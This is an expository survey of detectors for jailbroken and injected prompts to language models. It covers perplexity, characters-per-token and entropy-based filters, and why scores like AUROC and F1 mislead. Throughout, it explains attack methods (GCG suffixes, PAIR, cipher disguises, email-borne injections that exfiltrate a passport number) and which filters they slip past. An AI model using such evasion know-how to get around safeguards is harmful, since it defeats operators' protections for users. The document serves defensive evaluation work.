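# Detecting adversarially perturbed prompts to language models

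## Adversarial prompts and how detectors are measured

Companies train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as for instructions to build a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to answer anyway. Since 2023, attackers have had programs that write jailbreaks automatically, and researchers have responded with detectors, which examine a prompt, or the model's reaction to it, for traces of tampering. Some detectors look for text that no person would plausibly type. Others change a few characters to see whether the model's answer flips, or compare the model's internal activity with the activity that safe prompts produce.

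### Tokens, refusal and jailbreaks

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be single characters, punctuation marks, parts of words or whole words. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English of about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the reply is complete. Refusals are generated the same way, when something like "I'm sorry" is the likely opening. To get past a refusal, an attacker often mainly needs to change the probabilities of the first few tokens.

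Developers teach a model to refuse harmful prompts after its main training. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes two usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a smaller set of ideal responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Supervised fine-tuning needs few examples of refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues in which making refusals about 5% of the training pairs was often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts.

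Safety training still leaves gaps, and NIST sorts the hand-written jailbreaks that exploit them by two causes. The first is that a model may have abilities its safety training doesn't cover. For example, it may be able to interpret a request in a rare language or a simple cipher without having been trained to refuse requests in that form. The second is that the model is also trained to follow instructions and stay in character, and a prompt can make these goals conflict with its training to refuse.

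In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI traditionally trained the models behind ChatGPT either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's intent. They found this approach brittle when a prompt obscures the intent. OpenAI's newer method, which it used for GPT-5, trains the model on whether its output is safe, so it can give a partial, high-level answer. This complicates measuring jailbreaks, because a harmless partial answer contains no refusal.

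### Adversarial suffixes and semantic jailbreaks

An adversarial suffix is a string that an attacker finds by automated search and adds to the end of a harmful request. The request stays readable, while the suffix looks like random typing, with word fragments, stray brackets and punctuation in no sensible order. A human reader would ignore the suffix, but it changes the model's output probabilities enough that the reply begins by agreeing to the request.

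A semantic jailbreak contains no such noise. The attacker might ask the model to play a character who has no rules, set the request inside a survival story, or split it across several messages that each look innocent. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) gives a usable two-part test. The prompt must read as fluent ordinary language, and the attack must still work after any short stretch of the prompt is removed. The second condition is the harder one for a defender, because the harm lies in what the text means and there is no separate piece to cut out.

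Most of the detectors in the literature grew up around two attacks from 2023.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which searches for a suffix to add to an unchanged harmful request so that the model is likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The search uses the internals of open models to pick promising token replacements, but the suffix can also work on closed models that the attacker can only query.

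*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which uses one language model to write readable jailbreaks against another. The attacking model receives the target's reply and a verdict on whether the attempt worked, then revises its prompt and tries again.

In Chao and colleagues' comparison, GCG used around 256,000 queries per harmful request, while PAIR used at most 90. PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests against Vicuna, an open model of the time, and GCG on 56%. Both nearly always failed against Llama-2, where PAIR succeeded on 4% of requests and GCG on 2%.

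Papers do not always sort jailbreaks into the two kinds in the same way. Pratap and colleagues class PAIR as a "token-level" attack, a category they describe as statistically odd strings with the adversarial content packed into a compact region. That description fits GCG well but PAIR poorly, because PAIR's prompts are persuasive English. Chao and colleagues, who developed PAIR, more accurately call its prompts semantic. It is therefore useful to check which attacks were tested when a detector is said to "stop token-level jailbreaks".

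### Flagging, altering and training

A defender can flag a suspicious prompt, alter the prompt before the model reads it, or train the model to resist attacks. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) took this division from research on image classifiers and tried an example of each defense on language models. Their detector measured perplexity, which is roughly how surprising a text is to a language model. To alter prompts, they had another model paraphrase them or split the text into different tokens. They also tried adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks so that it learns to ignore them, but their attempts did not resolve the problem.

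Training has improved since, but it still needs work. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three ways of teaching refusal on three open models. They wanted refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, does not reduce general ability, and can be corrected with small edits. No method achieved all three.

Flagging a prompt leaves it unchanged, but the operator must then decide what to do about it and may block an innocent user. Altering prompts avoids that decision but can worsen the answer to every prompt altered. Jain and colleagues therefore thought paraphrasing was most realistic when combined with a detector, so that only flagged prompts are paraphrased. A false alarm then gives the user a slightly worse answer instead of no answer.

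SmoothLLM (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023), the best-known defence in this area, combines altering prompts with detecting attacks. It makes several randomly edited copies of a prompt, runs the model on each and takes a vote on whether the replies look like jailbreaks. This is alteration because the model reads only the edited copies. The vote is also a judgement about the original prompt, and the paper describes the procedure's aim as "to detect adversarial inputs". However, the user receives one of the replies that agrees with the vote, without an alert. The paper therefore reports how often attacks still succeed, whereas papers on pure detectors report how many attacks the detector caught, and neither figure can be converted into the other.

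### What the defender and the attacker can see

A defender who sees only text, such as a firm that builds a product on another company's model, can read the incoming prompt, pass it to a guard model (a separate model trained to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe), or send edited copies of the prompt and compare the replies. SmoothLLM needs only this kind of access.

A second group of methods requires token probabilities, which some commercial services return with each reply and others do not. When they are unavailable, a defender can score the prompt with a small open model instead. This measures how odd the text looks, but not how the protected model reacts to it.

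The richest signals come from internal activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer to produce its next-token probabilities. Only someone running the model can read these activations, so detectors that use them are limited to the model's developer and people who host models with public weights.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. In the standard security terms, which NIST uses, a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker can do little more than send queries, and a gray-box attacker falls somewhere in between. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Jain and colleagues argue that white-box security is too strict a standard here, because someone who holds the model's weights can fine-tune the refusals away and doesn't need a jailbreak. They suggest assuming that the detector and the model's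 weights stay secret, and limiting the attacker by computing budget instead.

That is a reasonable position for a company with a closed model. But it means a detector's published score holds only under one assumption about the attacker, and that assumption often favours the detector. Pratap and colleagues, for example, tested defences only against prompts that were already public, which nobody had tuned to get past those defences.

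### Attack success and its judges

The attack success rate (ASR) is the fraction of attack prompts that obtain a harmful answer. The judge that determines which answers count as harmful may be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model.

Automatic judges make many mistakes. Chao and colleagues had three experts label 100 prompts and responses, then compared six automatic judges against the majority label. GPT-4 matched that label 88% of the time. The rule-based check from the GCG paper misclassified 23% of the harmless responses as jailbreaks. Llama Guard, a guard model, misclassified only 7% of them but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. Chao and colleagues still chose Llama Guard because they preferred to undercount jailbreaks, so PAIR's published success rates may well be too low.

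Judges can also greatly overcount harmful responses. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) manually reviewed 40 responses that one standard benchmark's judge had marked as harmful. Only 3 met their stricter test of containing something a person could act on.

ASR also depends on the target model. Zou and colleagues reported success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in July 2023. When Chao and colleagues transferred GCG suffixes from Vicuna to a later version of GPT-4, using a different judge, the success rate was 4%. A low ASR with a defence in place proves little unless the ASR without it is also reported. Four of the six models that Pratap and colleagues tested refused all 100 single-message attacks without any defence, so no defence could have lowered the ASR for those models.

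### Scoring a detector

Most detectors produce a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which a prompt counts as suspicious. Several measures follow from that choice:

- The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of attack prompts that the detector flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of benign prompts that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged prompts that really are attacks.
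- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids the need to choose a threshold by averaging over all of them. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. AUROC equals the probability that a random attack scores above a random benign prompt, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect ranking.

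A deployed detector uses a single threshold, so its AUROC, which averages over all thresholds, can be high even when it catches few attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues tested detectors that read a model's internals, with the threshold set to flag about 5% of real users' benign prompts. Against one family of suffix attacks on Llama-2, a detector had an AUROC of 0.942 but caught only 11.4% of the attacks. On Llama-3, the AUROC was 0.918 and it caught 0.2%.

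A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss every attack at a low false positive rate. Suppose every attack scores higher than 94% of benign prompts and lower than the other 6%. The AUROC is then 0.94. A threshold that flags only 5% of benign prompts sits at the 95th percentile of benign scores, above all of the attacks, so the detector catches none of them. The Llama-2 result was similar, with detection rising from 11.4% to 100% as the measured false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

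A false positive rate holds only for the kind of benign prompt it was measured on. To set a threshold for a 5% rate, researchers score a sample of benign prompts and find the value that 95% of them fall below. Tehabsim and colleagues did this with Dolly, a collection of curated instructions, and then switched to prompts from real chatbot users, which are stranger than those written for datasets. The same detector flagged between 12% and 27% of the users' prompts, depending on the model it was protecting.

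### Why rare attacks swamp a detector

If 1 prompt in 1,000 is an attack, 100,000 prompts will include 100 attacks and 99,900 benign prompts. A detector that catches 95% of attacks and flags 5% of benign prompts would catch 95 of the attacks and flag 4,995 of the benign prompts. The operator would receive 5,090 alerts, of which 95 are real, so the detector's precision would be 1.9%.

In general, if p is the share of prompts that are attacks, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, then precision = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F). When p is tiny, most alerts are false unless F is tiny too. For half of the alerts to be real in this example, the false positive rate would have to drop from 5% to just under 0.1%.

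Now run the same detector on a benchmark in which half of the prompts are attacks.

| Per 100,000 prompts | Benchmark, half attacks | Traffic, 1 attack in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 50,000 | 100 |
| Attacks flagged | 47,500 | 95 |
| Benign prompts flagged | 2,500 | 4,995 |
| Precision | 95% | 1.9% |
| F1 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

The detector is the same in each column. Its true positive rate, false positive rate and AUROC are also the same, because they are calculated by treating attacks and benign prompts separately and don't depend on how many there are of each. Precision and F1 depend on the ratio of attacks to benign prompts, so their values on a balanced benchmark reflect the benchmark as much as the detector.

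In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of a related class of detectors, which look for hijacked AI agents in records of the agents' tool calls. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share. In the researchers' own experiment, a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of 7.6% when 2% of sessions were attacks, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. Precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% when they changed only how many of the harmless sessions were hard to tell from attacks.

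How much precision an operator needs depends on what an alert triggers. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) notes that more false alarms can be justified when an alert triggers a phone call to confirm a large money transfer than when it blocks routine calls. The paper also suggests checking only at high-stakes moments, when attacks make up a larger share of the detector's inputs.

The other remedy is a stricter threshold, but it misses more attacks. When Tehabsim and colleagues tightened the threshold to flag only 1% of benign prompts, none of the internal detectors they tested caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average across twelve attack families. If 1 in 1,000 prompts were an attack and a detector caught 42% of attacks while flagging 1% of benign prompts, about 24 of every 25 prompts it flagged would still be benign.

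## Perplexity filters

The earliest detectors used perplexity to try to measure how strange a GCG suffix looks. A language model can compute the perplexity of any text from the probabilities it assigns to the tokens. A perplexity filter flags any prompt that scores above a chosen threshold.

### The formula

For a text of t tokens, x₁ to xₜ:

perplexity = exp( −(1/t) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)] )

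Here p(x₂ | x₁) is the probability the model assigns to the second token given the first, and so on for later tokens. The less probable a token is, the more it adds to the total. Dividing by t gives the average per token, and the exponential undoes the logarithm. Equivalently, perplexity is the t-th root of 1 divided by the product of the probabilities. A text with a perplexity of 6 is as hard to predict, per token, as rolls of a fair six-sided die.

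Filters often skip the first token because nothing comes before it, which leaves five tokens to score in "Please water the plants on Friday". If the model gives "water" a probability of 0.04, "the" 0.5, "plants" 0.2, "on" 0.25 and "Friday" 0.1, the product is 0.0001. Its inverse is 10,000, and the fifth root of that, about 6.3, is the perplexity.

If the prompt also had a stray "xq" at the end, and the model gave it a probability of one in a million, the product of the probabilities would fall to one in ten billion. With six tokens, the perplexity would be the sixth root of ten billion, or about 46, which is about seven times what it was without "xq".

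Many filters get these probabilities from GPT-2, a small open model from 2019 that takes little compute to run. Different models give the same text different perplexities, so the threshold has to be retuned for each model.

### Long prompts and windows

Perplexity is an average, so ordinary text can drown out a short odd string. If a prompt consists of a request of r tokens and a suffix of s tokens, then

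log perplexity(prompt) = [r × log perplexity(request) + s × log perplexity(suffix)] / (r + s)

provided that each part's perplexity is measured in its place in the prompt. Suppose the ordinary text has a perplexity of 20 and a 20-token suffix has a perplexity of 10,000, spread evenly over its tokens.

| Ordinary tokens before the suffix | Perplexity of the whole prompt | Highest perplexity of any 10-token window |
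|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,260 | 10,000 |
| 180 | 37 | 10,000 |
| 980 | 23 | 10,000 |

The suffix is the same in each row. It raises the prompt's perplexity sharply after a one-line request but barely changes it after a long document, because perplexity is averaged over all the tokens.

The last column shows the standard remedy, a windowed filter, which Jain and colleagues tried in 2023. It splits the prompt into short stretches, computes the perplexity of each and flags the prompt if the highest exceeds the threshold. With windows of 10 tokens, a 20-token suffix always fills at least one window completely, so the surrounding text isn't averaged into that window's perplexity.

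This design is still in use. *SCI-Defense* (2026), a system for detecting product descriptions written to manipulate AI search rankings, includes a filter that runs GPT-2 over the first 1,024 tokens of a text in 10-token windows. The filter is meant to catch optimised gibberish, which contains no sales pitch for the system's other detectors to evaluate.

Checking perplexity in windows makes false alarms more likely on long prompts, because a long benign prompt has more chances to contain one strange stretch. If each window of ordinary text had a 0.1% chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, a prompt with 100 windows would trigger a false alarm 9.5% of the time. A one-token window would flag any prompt containing a sufficiently rare word, while a very long window would again dilute a short adversarial string with ordinary text.

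N-gram perplexity, a variant that needs less computation, uses the same formula but takes each token's probability from a table of how often that token follows the previous n − 1 tokens in a large collection of text. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) builds such a table for pairs of tokens from a trillion tokens of text. Its filter checks rolling windows of eight tokens, with a threshold that lets 99.9% of real text through. Because the filter relies on counts, anyone can look up which pair of tokens caused an alarm.

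### The first tests on GCG

The first detailed measurements came within weeks of GCG's publication. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) ran the GCG code against Vicuna on 67 harmful requests, which took 50 hours on one high-end graphics processor and produced 1,407 prompts. They used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of these prompts, 79 jailbreaks written by people, and about 175,000 benign prompts. They counted a prompt as an attack based on its purpose, whether or not it would have worked.

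In Alon and Kamfonas's tests, nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, and every prompt they considered a real attack scored above 200. Prompts that still had GCG's starting suffix, a row of 20 exclamation marks, scored below 18. Perplexity measures only predictability, and such a row is very easy to predict even though it is meaningless. These prompts did no harm in the tests, so they set them aside.

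Alon and Kamfonas compared filters by F2 score, 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall), which gives more weight to recall than F1 does. The best single perplexity threshold was 997. Some benign prompts had perplexities ten times higher than the attacks, so no threshold could separate the two groups cleanly. But many of those benign prompts were very short, while a GCG prompt is always fairly long because it contains a full request plus a suffix. They therefore trained a classifier made of many small decision trees on two features, perplexity and length in tokens.

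| Filter | F2, all test attacks | F2, without human-written jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Classifier on perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

The classifier caught 355 of the 359 real GCG attacks in the test set. Together with the F2 scores, this implies only one or two false alarms on roughly 26,000 benign test prompts. But two-thirds of the benign prompts came from a single instruction dataset, and Alon and Kamfonas wanted data closer to what people actually type.

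It also missed all 23 of the human-written jailbreaks in the test set. Those prompts are fluent English with ordinary perplexity, so neither feature distinguished them from harmless prompts. In 2026, Pratap and colleagues tested a perplexity detector that flagged none of 3,000 records of fluent attacks. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak defences, describes perplexity filters as limited to GCG-type attacks with unreadable suffixes.

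A later reproduction of Alon and Kamfonas's experiment gives another reason to be wary of the 99.1%. In their plot of perplexity against length, the GCG prompts fell in a neat band, with longer prompts scoring lower. The reproduction found that this pattern, which looks like a distinctive signature of an attack, emerges from the perplexity formula itself. The pattern can be recreated using only the length and perplexity of the request and of the suffix.

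The reason is that GCG's suffix stays at about 20 tokens by default, so in the weighted average above, a longer request lowers the prompt's perplexity. The classifier therefore learned, at least in part, to recognize a 20-token suffix that follows a one-sentence request. If the same suffix followed a thousand tokens of ordinary text, the prompt would fall far from that band, among the benign prompts.

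### The cost to ordinary users

At about the same time, Jain and colleagues tested perplexity filters with five open models, using each model's own probabilities to score prompts. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain request, meaning one without an adversarial suffix, in AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The filter therefore let through all the plain requests and left the model to refuse them. For the windowed version, they used 10-token windows and set the threshold at the highest window perplexity in AdvBench.

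Against unmodified GCG suffixes, the plain filter let through 1% of the attacks on ChatGLM and none on the other four models. The windowed filter let through none. Without a filter, the same attacks succeeded 79% of the time against Vicuna and 96% against Guanaco, another open chat model. The suffixes were not optimised for low perplexity, which would have made the test harder for any perplexity filter.

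The trouble came with Jain and colleagues' benign prompts, which were ordinary instructions from a benchmark called AlpacaEval.

| Scoring model | Flagged by plain filter | Flagged by windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

Jain and colleagues called the filter heavy-handed and said that rejecting this many benign requests would be untenable. If 1 prompt in 1,000 were an attack, a filter that caught every attack and flagged 6.3% of benign prompts would raise about 63 false alarms for each attack it caught.

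The spread between models probably has something to do with how the threshold was set. The threshold is the maximum perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, so it can shift because of one odd request, or one that happens to have a high perplexity under a particular model. The false positive rates of 6% and 9% resulted from this threshold and were not chosen directly.

These false alarms affect some people far more than others. Alon and Kamfonas found high perplexity in benign prompts that were single words or short phrases, particularly ones with non-English text, mathematics, program code, misspellings or unusual symbols. A filter that scores prompts with GPT-2 is therefore most likely to flag benign prompts from people who write in other languages, programmers who paste in code, students who include equations and anyone who spells badly. It may also flag a message like "thx, shorter pls" halfway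 through a conversation, because it scores the message without the earlier exchange that would make it predictable.

Perplexity can't always be calculated for one-word messages. Alon and Kamfonas got no value for messages such as "hi", "yes", "continue" and "389", which have no token after the first to predict. A filter needs a separate rule for such messages.

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails library deals with part of this problem by checking only prompts of more than 20 words. Its documentation, *Jailbreak Protection*, describes a check that uses a larger version of GPT-2 to score the beginning and end of the prompt separately, and flags the prompt if either has a perplexity above about 1,846. NVIDIA reports that this catches 49 of 50 GCG-style attacks and flags 0.04% of prompts that aren't jailbreaks.

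At that false positive rate, and with 1 attack in 1,000 prompts, about 7 in 10 alerts would be for real attacks, far better than with the filters of 2023. But the threshold is the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 attacks, so catching 49 of them was guaranteed. A fair test would need attacks that weren't used to set the threshold. NVIDIA also says the check is only for English and will produce significantly more false positives on other languages and on code.

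The same library has a second check that divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags high values, so it picks out long, predictable prompts. Human-written jailbreaks often fit that description because they contain pages of role-play instructions, but many legitimate prompts fit it too. At its default setting, the check catches 31% of jailbreaks and flags 7.4% of other prompts. NVIDIA's staff reviewed the false alarms and found some mislabelled examples and many prompts resembling the standing instructions that developers write for chatbots.

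Tuning the threshold can't help when benign prompts have as high a perplexity as the attacks. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) chose benign prompts to match the perplexities of fluent adversarial suffixes, taking half from a multilingual set of questions. On Llama-2, whole-prompt perplexity then had an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than chance, so their own detector tracks changes in next-token entropy instead.

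### Injected instructions in Gemini

Most of this evidence comes from small open models and from GCG. Google DeepMind tested a perplexity filter on its own commercial models against a related attack, indirect prompt injection. The attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read on a user's behalf, such as an email. The user asks only for a summary, but if the injection works, the model follows the planted instructions and, for example, sends the user's passport number to the attacker.

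In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) generated such instructions with three automated attacks. Beam Search adds a suffix of random-looking tokens, much as GCG does. Actor Critic and TAP produce readable text and revise it based on the target model's responses. The filter scored only the retrieved material because that is the only part the attacker controls.

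Shi and colleagues tested a perplexity filter on early versions of Gemini 1.5, with the threshold set to flag 1% of benign emails. The filter detected 75% of the gibberish injections that Beam Search produced against the smaller model, Flash, and 68.75% of those against the larger one, Pro. It detected none of the fluent injections from Actor Critic or TAP on either model. These results follow the same pattern as those from 2023.

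They also tried different window sizes and got the best results with 20 tokens, twice the length Jain and colleagues used. In that experiment, the filter caught 81% of Beam Search injections with no false positives, and 90.5% with a false positive rate of about 1%. They doubted that any one threshold or window size would suit every topic, since code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity.

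The results on Gemini 2.0 look much worse. Shi and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model revealed the passport number and the filter did not flag the injection. They generated several injections with each method, tried each one on hundreds of conversations, and reported the success rate of the best. They again allowed the filter a 1% false positive rate, which they considered high.

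| Attack | Best injection, no defence | Best injection, perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | 98.6% | 97.8% |
| Actor Critic | 96.8% | 65.4% |
| TAP | 100% | 99.8% |

Nobody had designed these injections to evade the filter. Yet against Beam Search, the attack it should handle best, it made almost no difference.

The contrast with Gemini 1.5 is at least partly due to a difference in what the figures measure. The earlier figures give the share of injections that the filter detects, while the later ones are for the single injection that does best with the filter in place. A filter can catch three-quarters of an attacker's attempts and still miss one that works nearly every time. The second measure is more realistic for a defender, because an attacker who can send the same email to thousands of people needs only one injection that works.

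The drop in Actor Critic's success rate from 96.8% to 65.4% is surprising, because Shi and colleagues expected the filter to be useful only against Beam Search. They reasoned that the other two methods produce natural language with no significant spikes in perplexity. A 65.4% success rate is still unacceptably high for an attack that steals passport numbers.

A model already computes the probabilities of a prompt's tokens while processing it, so a perplexity filter built into the model's own software may add almost no computation. Running a separate scoring model is slower. NVIDIA measured an average of 115 milliseconds per prompt for its GPT-2 checks on a GPU and about two seconds on a CPU.

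### Counting characters per token

*Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) describes a filter that takes even less compute because it uses no language model. It targets jailbreaks in which the attacker disguises a request with a cipher or an encoding. A guard model may fail to recognise the disguised request, while the more capable model it protects can decode and answer it.

The method relies on how tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, build their vocabularies. Most use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often in a large body of text, so common words end up as single tokens. Enciphered words are rare in that text, so the tokenizer splits them into short fragments. Zychlinski and Kainan give the example of a 613-character passage from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech. GPT-4o's tokenizer split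 the original into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After they shifted every letter three places along the alphabet, the same passage took 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token.

The filter divides the number of characters in a prompt by the number of tokens and flags the prompt if the result is below a threshold. The best threshold was between 2.69 and 2.92, depending on the tokenizer. Every prompt has to go through a tokenizer anyway, so the only added work is a division.

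Zychlinski and Kainan tested this on about 20,000 English prompts and five disguised versions of each. The disguises were the shifted alphabet, reversed text, binary code, Base64 (a standard way of writing data as letters and digits) and leetspeak, which swaps letters for similar-looking numbers. Overall, the filter was right 99.7% to 99.9% of the time with each of four tokenizers.

Five-sixths of that collection was disguised text, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of false alarms, but the separate results for each disguise allow an estimate. With a given tokenizer, the filter was equally accurate on four of the five disguises, for example 99.6% with GPT-4o's. Those four comparisons used the same benign prompts, so nearly all of the errors were probably benign prompts that the filter flagged. If so, the false positive rate was about 0.8% for GPT-4o's tokenizer and between 0.4% and 1.2%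 across all four tokenizers. Reversed text was slightly harder to catch, and the filter seems to have missed about 0.5% of it or less. Zychlinski and Kainan chose the thresholds on the same prompts, so error rates would probably be somewhat higher on new ones.

The filter works on prompts as short as about three tokens, where perplexity is least reliable. It can therefore also check a prompt through a small sliding window to look for an encoded passage inside normal text. Zychlinski and Kainan demonstrate this on an example with a five-token window but give no error rates for it. Because a sliding window makes many checks per prompt, its false positive rate could be well above 1%.

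The basic rule also mistakes ordinary Chinese and Arabic for ciphers, because they too have few characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan address this with a second tokenizer, GPT-2's, which often breaks a single Chinese character into several tokens. Converting each of those tokens back to text separately produces more characters than the original had, whereas the two counts match for text in the Latin alphabet. The filter's operator can therefore compare the counts to identify prompts in other scripts and keep the basic rule from flagging them. Zychlinski and Kainan did not study ciphers written in Chinese or Arabic, so how to detect those remains an open question.

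On the same collection, perplexity alone, computed with three small recent models, did not clearly separate disguised prompts from normal ones. This may be partly because some encodings are quite regular. Binary code, for instance, is a long run of ones and zeros, which a model can predict fairly well, just as GPT-2 could predict the exclamation marks.

Zychlinski and Kainan did not test whether counting characters per token would catch a GCG suffix. It might not, because GCG builds its suffixes from the tokenizer's vocabulary, which includes many whole words and long fragments, so a nonsensical suffix can still have a normal number of characters per token. An operator worried about both kinds of attack would need both filters and would have to accept the false alarms from each.

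## Detecting a change of pattern inside a prompt

A windowed perplexity filter cuts a prompt at fixed intervals that rarely line up with an adversarial suffix, so the operator learns only roughly where the odd text is. Finding the point where the odd text begins would let the operator delete that text and pass the rest to a safety-trained model, which would usually refuse it if it were harmful. Looking for a change might also avoid flagging benign text that is unusual throughout, such as program code, because its pattern doesn't change partway through.

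### Labelling each token

*Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) labels every token in a prompt as normal or adversarial. It compares two probabilities for each token. p₀ is the probability that a small language model such as GPT-2 gives the token in its context. p₁ is the probability of drawing that token at random from all tokens made of printable characters. This random draw is a crude model of a GCG suffix.

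Picking the larger probability for each token separately would flag a lot of rare words. The detector therefore also favours giving neighbouring tokens the same label. With cᵢ = 1 for an adversarial token and 0 for a normal one, it chooses the labels that minimise

−Σ [(1 − cᵢ) log p₀(xᵢ) + cᵢ log p₁(xᵢ)] + λ Σ |cᵢ₊₁ − cᵢ| + μ Σ cᵢ

The first sum is small when the labels fit the probabilities. The second adds a penalty of λ each time the label changes from one token to the next, and the third adds μ for every adversarial label. An algorithm finds the best labels in time proportional to the prompt's length.

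Suppose λ is 20 and μ is 0, the settings Hu and colleagues chose for one version of GPT-2. Labelling a single mid-sentence word as adversarial takes two label changes, which adds a penalty of 40. That is worthwhile only if the word is about 10¹⁷ times less probable under the language model than under random choice, which hardly ever happens. A 20-token suffix that runs to the end of the prompt takes only one change, so the penalty is 1 per token, and each token needs to be only about 2.7 times less probable under the language model than under random choice.

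Hu and colleagues also built a version that gives each token a probability of being adversarial, which they display as a heat map over the text. They tested both versions on 107 GCG prompts. Even with the smallest GPT-2, both perfectly separated the attacks from prompts without a suffix. On individual tokens, the version described above had a precision of 99.4% and a recall of 95.9%.

The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because the prompts without a suffix were plain requests from the same source as the attacks, with none of the code, foreign languages or bad spelling that perplexity filters handle poorly. The method also depends on the suffix being gibberish. A random draw gives each token a probability of one in tens of thousands, and a language model gives nearly every token of a fluent suffix a higher probability than that, so the detector would label such a suffix normal.

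### Next-token entropy

Alshaalan and Rodrigues designed their detector, CPD Online, for fluent suffixes. It tracks next-token entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty about the next token before that token appears. Perplexity is calculated from surprisal, the negative log probability of the token that does appear. After "The capital of France is", entropy is low because a model gives "Paris" nearly all the probability, but surprisal is high if the next word is "cheese".

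The entropy at position t is

H_t = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary and p(v) is the probability that v comes next. If the model is certain of the next token, the entropy is 0. If it considers 100 tokens equally likely, the entropy is log 100, or about 4.6.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest that a fluent suffix raises the entropy because an attacker's search needs positions where many continuations are plausible, so that it can pick a token that helps the attack without making the text read badly. This intuition is unproven, but it would explain why the entropy stays high through a suffix whose individual tokens look unremarkable.

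What counts as high entropy depends on the model, so the detector takes its baseline from the system prompt, the instructions that a developer puts before every user's message. It computes the entropy at each token of the system prompt and takes the median, μ₀. It then finds the median distance of those entropies from μ₀, known as the median absolute deviation, and multiplies it by 1.4826 to get a scale, σ₀. The multiplier makes σ₀ equal to the standard deviation for data that follow a bell curve. Medians keep a few extreme tokens from distorting the baseline.

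Each token in the user's message then gets a standardised score:

Z_t = (H_t − μ₀) / σ₀

For example, if the system prompt has a median entropy of 2.0 and a median absolute deviation of 1.0, a user token with an entropy of 3.5 scores about 1.

### Adding up small shifts

The detector feeds these scores into CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, a method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 and that is common in industrial quality control. It keeps a running total that starts at zero:

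W_t = max(0, W_(t−1) + Z_t − k)

High scores raise the total and low scores lower it, but never below zero. The detector subtracts the slack, k, at every step so that slight rises don't build up. It raises an alarm at the first token where the total reaches a threshold, h, and estimates that the suffix began just after the total was last at zero. Other detectors keep a similar total over the turns of a conversation.

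Here is a six-token example with k = 0 and h = 4.

| Token | Score Z | Running total W |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 4.5 |

The alarm comes at token 6. The total was last zero at token 2, so the estimated onset is token 3. No single score is above 1.4, so a filter looking for one extreme token would have found little. With k = 0.5, the total would end at only 2.5 and trigger no alarm.

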